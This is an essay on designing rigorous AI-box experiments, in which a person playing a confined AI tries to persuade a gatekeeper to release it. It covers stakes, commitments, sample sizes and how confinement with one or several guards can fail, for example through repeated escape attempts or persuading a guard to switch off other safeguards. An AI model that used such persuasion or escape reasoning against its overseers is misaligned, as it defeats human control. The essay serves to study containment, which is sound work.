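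The gatekeeper would need more evidence if safe AIs were rarer. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, a paper on how people decide between two possibilities from noisy evidence, gives a formula that combines the payoffs with the starting odds. If only one AI in five is safe, the evidence must multiply the odds of safety by 4 to justify release when the payoffs are equal, and by 20 when $900 is at risk.

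This design can show how much money a gatekeeper will give up to keep his word. With $900 at risk and a 90% chance that the AI is safe, releasing it is worth nothing on average and refusing loses $80. A gatekeeper who trusts the checks and still refuses gives up $80. In Yudkowsky's games, by contrast, the gatekeeper was always better off financially if he kept his word.

But a release below the threshold doesn't prove that the AI player talked the gatekeeper into a mistake. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports experiments in which about 200 people per condition made simple left-or-right judgements. They adjusted their thresholds in the right direction in every condition, but too little to maximise their earnings. A gatekeeper with $900 at risk might likewise adjust too little and release the AI at 75% without any persuasion. The organiser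 therefore needs a second group of gatekeepers who see the same checks but hear no arguments.

To avoid asking gatekeepers to risk $900 of their own money, the organiser can divide every sum by ten and give each gatekeeper $90 at the start. This leaves the threshold unchanged because it depends on the ratio of the costs. The gatekeeper then leaves with $100 after a right decision, $80 after wrongly refusing and nothing after wrongly releasing. But people may care less about a small sum, or about money they have only just received.

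### Measuring the commitment

An interview before the game should establish what the gatekeeper thinks would happen if the AI were released, and whether he believes it. It should also distinguish "I can't imagine being persuaded" from "I will refuse". Finney wanted the interview to be public, but an audience would put the gatekeeper's reputation at stake, and the AI player could study his answers. The organiser could avoid both problems by recording the interview and publishing it after the game.

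The gatekeeper should also state the probability that he will release the AI, so that the organiser can score the forecast. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a release counting as 1 and a refusal as 0. Lower scores are better. Tarwedge, who forecast 0% and released the AI, gets the worst possible score of 1. SoundLogic's revised forecast of 10% scores 0.81, and Tuxedage's anonymous gatekeeper and Alexei both score almost zero. The four scores average 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by forecasting 50% every time. With only four forecasts, a single different outcome could have reversed that comparison.

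Paying gatekeepers for accurate forecasts would be a mistake, because it would change the stakes. If the organiser paid $100 minus $100 times the score, a gatekeeper who forecast a 2% chance of release would receive $99.96 for refusing and $3.96 for releasing the AI, so releasing it would cost them an extra $96.

Written reasons for refusing are useful because they reveal conditions that a bare statement leaves out. When Alexei claimed "It's not that hard to say no!", for example, he didn't mention the exception he later worried about, a backstory in which release was obviously safe. If the gatekeeper writes down his reasons and any exceptions beforehand, he can't easily decide later that his commitment never covered the case he faces. Someone who reads the log can also see whether the AI player answered those reasons or the gatekeeper gave in for some other reason.

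The organiser should ask the gatekeeper about motives before the game, immediately afterwards and again after a delay. Before SoundLogic disowned his decision, he said he would be more interested in how he felt "in a week or so". The questions should cover curiosity, money, tiredness, sympathy for the AI player and any wish to influence the debate about AI.

Gatekeepers' estimates after a game of how other people would fare call for caution. By the time Tuxedage had played Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper, he had won one of his four games as the AI player. Yet Alexei gave him an 80% chance against an average person, and the anonymous gatekeeper gave him 90%. Before the game, the anonymous gatekeeper had also thought that an oracle AI would have an 80% chance against an average person but only 50% against himself. He raised both estimates afterwards but still thought he was harder to persuade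 than most people.

Stating a commitment may change what people do. In the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, people who received advice stated a preference before deciding, but those who received none did not, so a difference between the groups could come from the advice or from having stated a preference. An organiser can isolate the effect of stating a commitment by asking only a random half of the gatekeepers for one.

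### Checking that the gatekeeper took part

Tuxedage complained that Yudkowsky's rules let the gatekeeper type "k" after everything the AI player writes, or browse other websites during the game. Tuxedage's own rules forbid both, which is sensible when testing whether arguments can persuade people. But an organiser testing whether a trained guard would keep the AI contained should allow "k" replies, since the guard's training may recommend them.

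Researchers who run online persuasion experiments use automatic checks that catch the laziest participants. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) excludes conversations in which a person's messages average under ten characters or their replies average under five seconds. A gatekeeper who typed "No, sorry." every ten seconds would still pass. A better check would be to ask him afterwards to summarise the AI's strongest argument, and to compare his answer with the log.

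Excluding inattentive gatekeepers also raises the release rate, because most of them will have refused. Suppose 10 of 50 gatekeepers release the AI, and 15 of the 40 who refuse weren't paying attention. The release rate is 20% among all gatekeepers and 29% among the 35 who paid attention. The organiser should decide how to test attention before any games begin, and publish both rates afterwards.

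People can also hand the conversation over to an AI assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for everyone and stopped human persuaders from typing while waiting for a reply. An organiser could do the same, though a determined gatekeeper could still consult a model on another screen.

### A trusted reader of the log

Outsiders can't check a game if its log is secret, but publishing the log would probably make both players more guarded. One reader offered Tuxedage an extra $100 if he won another game and published the dialogue. Tuxedage answered that it would probably cost less to get him to play again than to release a log.

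One of Datawitch's commenters proposed a trusted reader, which is a reasonable compromise. Yudkowsky's list of possible variants includes a third-party judge, who would follow the chat and decide whether the AI had tricked the gatekeeper into accepting a dangerous gift. The judge could also report whether both players kept the rules, whether the gatekeeper engaged with the arguments, whether the AI player answered the reasons written in advance, and whether either player mentioned money or publicity outside the story.

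Tuxedage's readers were people he had already played against. Two strangers who read the log separately and don't know the stakes would be better. They should judge the gatekeeper's effort before seeing the final exchange, since the earlier replies may look weaker to someone who knows that the gatekeeper gave in. If the two readers disagree, the organiser should report it.

A reader can't detect a payment the players arranged privately. Pairing strangers at random, shortly before the game, would make such a deal much harder. Announcing every game in advance, as Yudkowsky recommended, would also stop players from reporting only the games in which the AI was released.

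### Distress as a limit on the stakes

These games can hurt their players. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky writes that the effort and the losing "wrecked me for that day and the day afterward". Tuxedage said that losing to Alexei affected him for days and that some of the approaches he had prepared, all within the rules, disgusted him. SoundLogic thought one approach would have seriously upset him for a long time if Tuxedage had carried it out properly. Another of Tuxedage's gatekeepers, who had won, called his game emotionally wrecking and didn't expect to play again soon.

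Many readers find these reports baffling, some suspect exaggeration, and the players may be unusual. But higher stakes probably make the problem worse, because they give the AI player a reason to push harder and the gatekeeper a reason to endure it. An organiser should cap the stakes at a sum every gatekeeper can comfortably lose, even if a larger sum would be more informative.

One commenter on *AI box experiment*, the LessWrong post in which Double looked for an opponent, argued that organisers should explicitly warn gatekeepers about unpleasant content but leave the AI player free to use it. Organisers should give at least that warning. They could also forbid abuse, since they are studying persuasion, not endurance, and they should talk to both players afterwards. Liu and colleagues, for example, finished by telling their quiz takers whether the persuader had been a person or an AI and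 what the right answers were.

Gatekeepers must also be free to leave, which conflicts with Yudkowsky's minimum time. Under Tuxedage's rules, a gatekeeper who leaves early loses, so an AI player could win by making the conversation unbearable. One alternative is to count an early exit as a separate outcome, return the deposit and withhold any prize for refusing to release the AI. The gatekeeper could leave without a penalty but couldn't collect the prize by leaving at once. A player has proposed a shutdown option that costs both sides money, but costs the gatekeeper less than releasing the AI would. That would discourage abuse, but a distressed gatekeeper would still lose money by stopping.

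### Why chance should decide the stakes

In the recorded games, most gatekeepers who played for large sums had offered those sums themselves. They may have been richer, more curious or more determined than those who played for $20, so comparing the two groups doesn't show the effect of the money. If the organiser assigns the stakes at random, such differences tend to even out between the groups.

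Every volunteer should agree to play for the largest stake, $500, and complete the interview and forecast before a random draw decides who plays for that stake and who plays for nothing. If the organiser drew first, some people would drop out on hearing that they had $500 to lose, and the groups would no longer be comparable. The comparison applies only to people willing to risk $500. To learn who is willing, the organiser can run a separate experiment that offers the deposit to a random half of a larger pool, as Giné and colleagues did with smokers.

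AI players should also be assigned to gatekeepers at random. If a talented AI player happened to face most of the low-stakes gatekeepers, those gatekeepers would lose more often, and having more money at stake would appear to protect the others. The AI player's reward should be the same in every game, unlike in Yudkowsky's later games, which changed the stakes for both sides at once. The AI player also should not know what the gatekeeper has at stake.

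Hackenburg and colleagues had a computer assign people to a human or AI persuader as they arrived, while both kinds were available. People assigned to a human were less likely to be matched, because a human persuader had to be free, so the researchers checked that this had not affected the AI's advantage. An AI-box study in which people play the AI would need a similar check, because gatekeepers who wait for an opponent may be more patient than those who give up.

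### How many games are enough

It takes many refusals to show that gatekeepers rarely release the AI. If each gatekeeper releases it with probability r, the chance that all n of them refuse is (1 − r)^n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, uses the same formula for treatments that have not yet harmed anyone. To say with 95% confidence that r is below 5%, the organiser needs 0.95^n to be below 0.05. That requires 59 refusals in a row, since the value is 0.051 for 58 refusals and 0.048 for 59.

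*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains the rule of three, a shortcut used by drug safety researchers. If something has not happened in n trials, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, which is 5.1% for 59 games. The shortcut is inaccurate for very short runs. Sly won both his games as a gatekeeper and found it trivial, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 78% for his chance of releasing the AI in such a game.

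Even good guards can fail this test. If their true release rate is 1%, there is a 45% chance that at least one of 59 will release the AI. If that happens, the organiser must not discard that game and restart the count. A plan that allows one release needs 93 games to support the same conclusion, and the organiser has to choose between the two plans before starting.

Comparing different stakes takes more games. Suppose 40% of gatekeepers release the AI when they have nothing at stake, and a deposit would reduce this to 20%. The organiser needs about 82 games in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 435 games in each group.

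To show that money protects people against persuasion and doesn't just discourage curiosity, the organiser must add two groups who only chat with the AI player, one with a deposit and one without. In the earlier invented example, persuasion raised the release rate by 20 percentage points without money at stake and by 2 points with it. Detecting that 18-point difference takes about 178 games in each of the four groups, or 712 in all.

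Organisers should also expect to lose some games. Of the 413 games in the role-play experiment by Moore and colleagues, 47 were incomplete and another 182 did not meet the researchers' conditions, which left 184. At that rate, an organiser who needs 164 usable games would have to start about 370. Running a small pilot first is the best way to choose the number of games. Liu and colleagues simulated their experiment from pilot data and concluded that they needed 1,050 people for a 90% chance of detecting a fairly small effect.

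At two hours each, 164 games take 328 hours, and some players found the experience harrowing. Using an AI model as the AI player would spare the human persuaders and make the opponent more consistent. But the results would apply only to that model, and a newer one might be more persuasive.

### Whether a 1% release rate defeats confinement

As one participant argued to Shulman, a box can be at most 99% secure if there is a 1% chance of persuading the guard to open it. But if 100 serious attempts each have an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

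Shulman's reply, that other safeguards can make attempts rarer, is also stronger when the AI has many opportunities to escape. Suppose it has 100, each with a 1% chance of success, but the risk of punishment or the hope of a reward for good behaviour leads it to try on only two. The chance of a release then falls from 63% to about 2%. This depends on giving the AI an attractive alternative to escape, since even a 1% chance is worth taking if it has nothing better. The participant who raised the 1% argument also warned that an AI able to persuade the guard to release it could persuade him to switch off the other safeguards.

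That last objection applies only to safeguards the guard controls. A commenter on Tuxedage's post suggested adding a second gatekeeper, unknown to the AI, who reads the conversation and must also agree to any release, and a delay before the release takes effect. The delay is worth taking seriously because SoundLogic changed his mind, and a delay long enough for his "phase" to pass might have kept the AI in.

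If two guards must both agree to release the AI, and each has an independent 1% chance of agreeing, the combined chance is 0.01%. But an argument that works on one guard is more likely to work on the next. If the second guard agrees 20% of the time when the first has, the chance rises to 0.2%. Yudkowsky's list of variants also includes a committee whose members are supposed to act together but can each free the AI alone. Adding people to that committee makes it less secure. With five independent members at 1% each, the chance that at least one releases the AI is 4.9%.

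The 1% argument is therefore a strong objection to relying on a single guard, but a weaker one to confinement with several safeguards. It also limits what any test can show. An organiser would need 299 refusals in a row to show with 95% confidence that the release rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. Even then, the result would apply only to AI players as persuasive as those in the test.

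### Reading a single result

In the table, a commitment counts as tested if the gatekeeper gave convincing reasons in an interview, forecast a very low chance of release and had no obvious motive to lose. This assumes that the gatekeeper paid attention and that a trusted reader found no breach of the rules.

| Commitment | Cost of release | Outcome | Most reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | High | Release | Strong evidence that a committed person can be persuaded |
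| Tested | High | Refusal | The commitment and the money together were enough against this AI player |
| Tested | Low | Release | Something in the conversation probably moved him, and the log should show whether it was the AI's case |
| Tested | Low | Refusal | The commitment may have been enough alone, if the AI player was good |
| Only stated | High | Release | The pull was worth more than the money, unless he didn't care about the money |
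| Only stated | High | Refusal | The money may be the whole explanation |
| Only stated | Low | Release | Curiosity or boredom could explain it |
| Only stated | Low | Refusal | Very weak evidence of anything |

Under a two-sided payoff, interpreting the result also depends on what the gatekeeper knew. If the checks indicated a 90% chance that the AI was safe, releasing it was good judgement even if the card later showed that it was unsafe. If he released it when that chance was only 30%, the AI player probably talked him into it, even if the AI turned out to be harmless.

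McFadzean's game belongs in the row for a stated commitment, a low cost and a release. His flat prediction and his careful answer about a transhuman AI make boredom a less convincing explanation for the release than it would be for most volunteers, but nobody asked him for his reasons. Shulman's game belongs two rows higher, where his indifference to the money is noted as the exception. No published game with a human gatekeeper clearly belongs in the top row.
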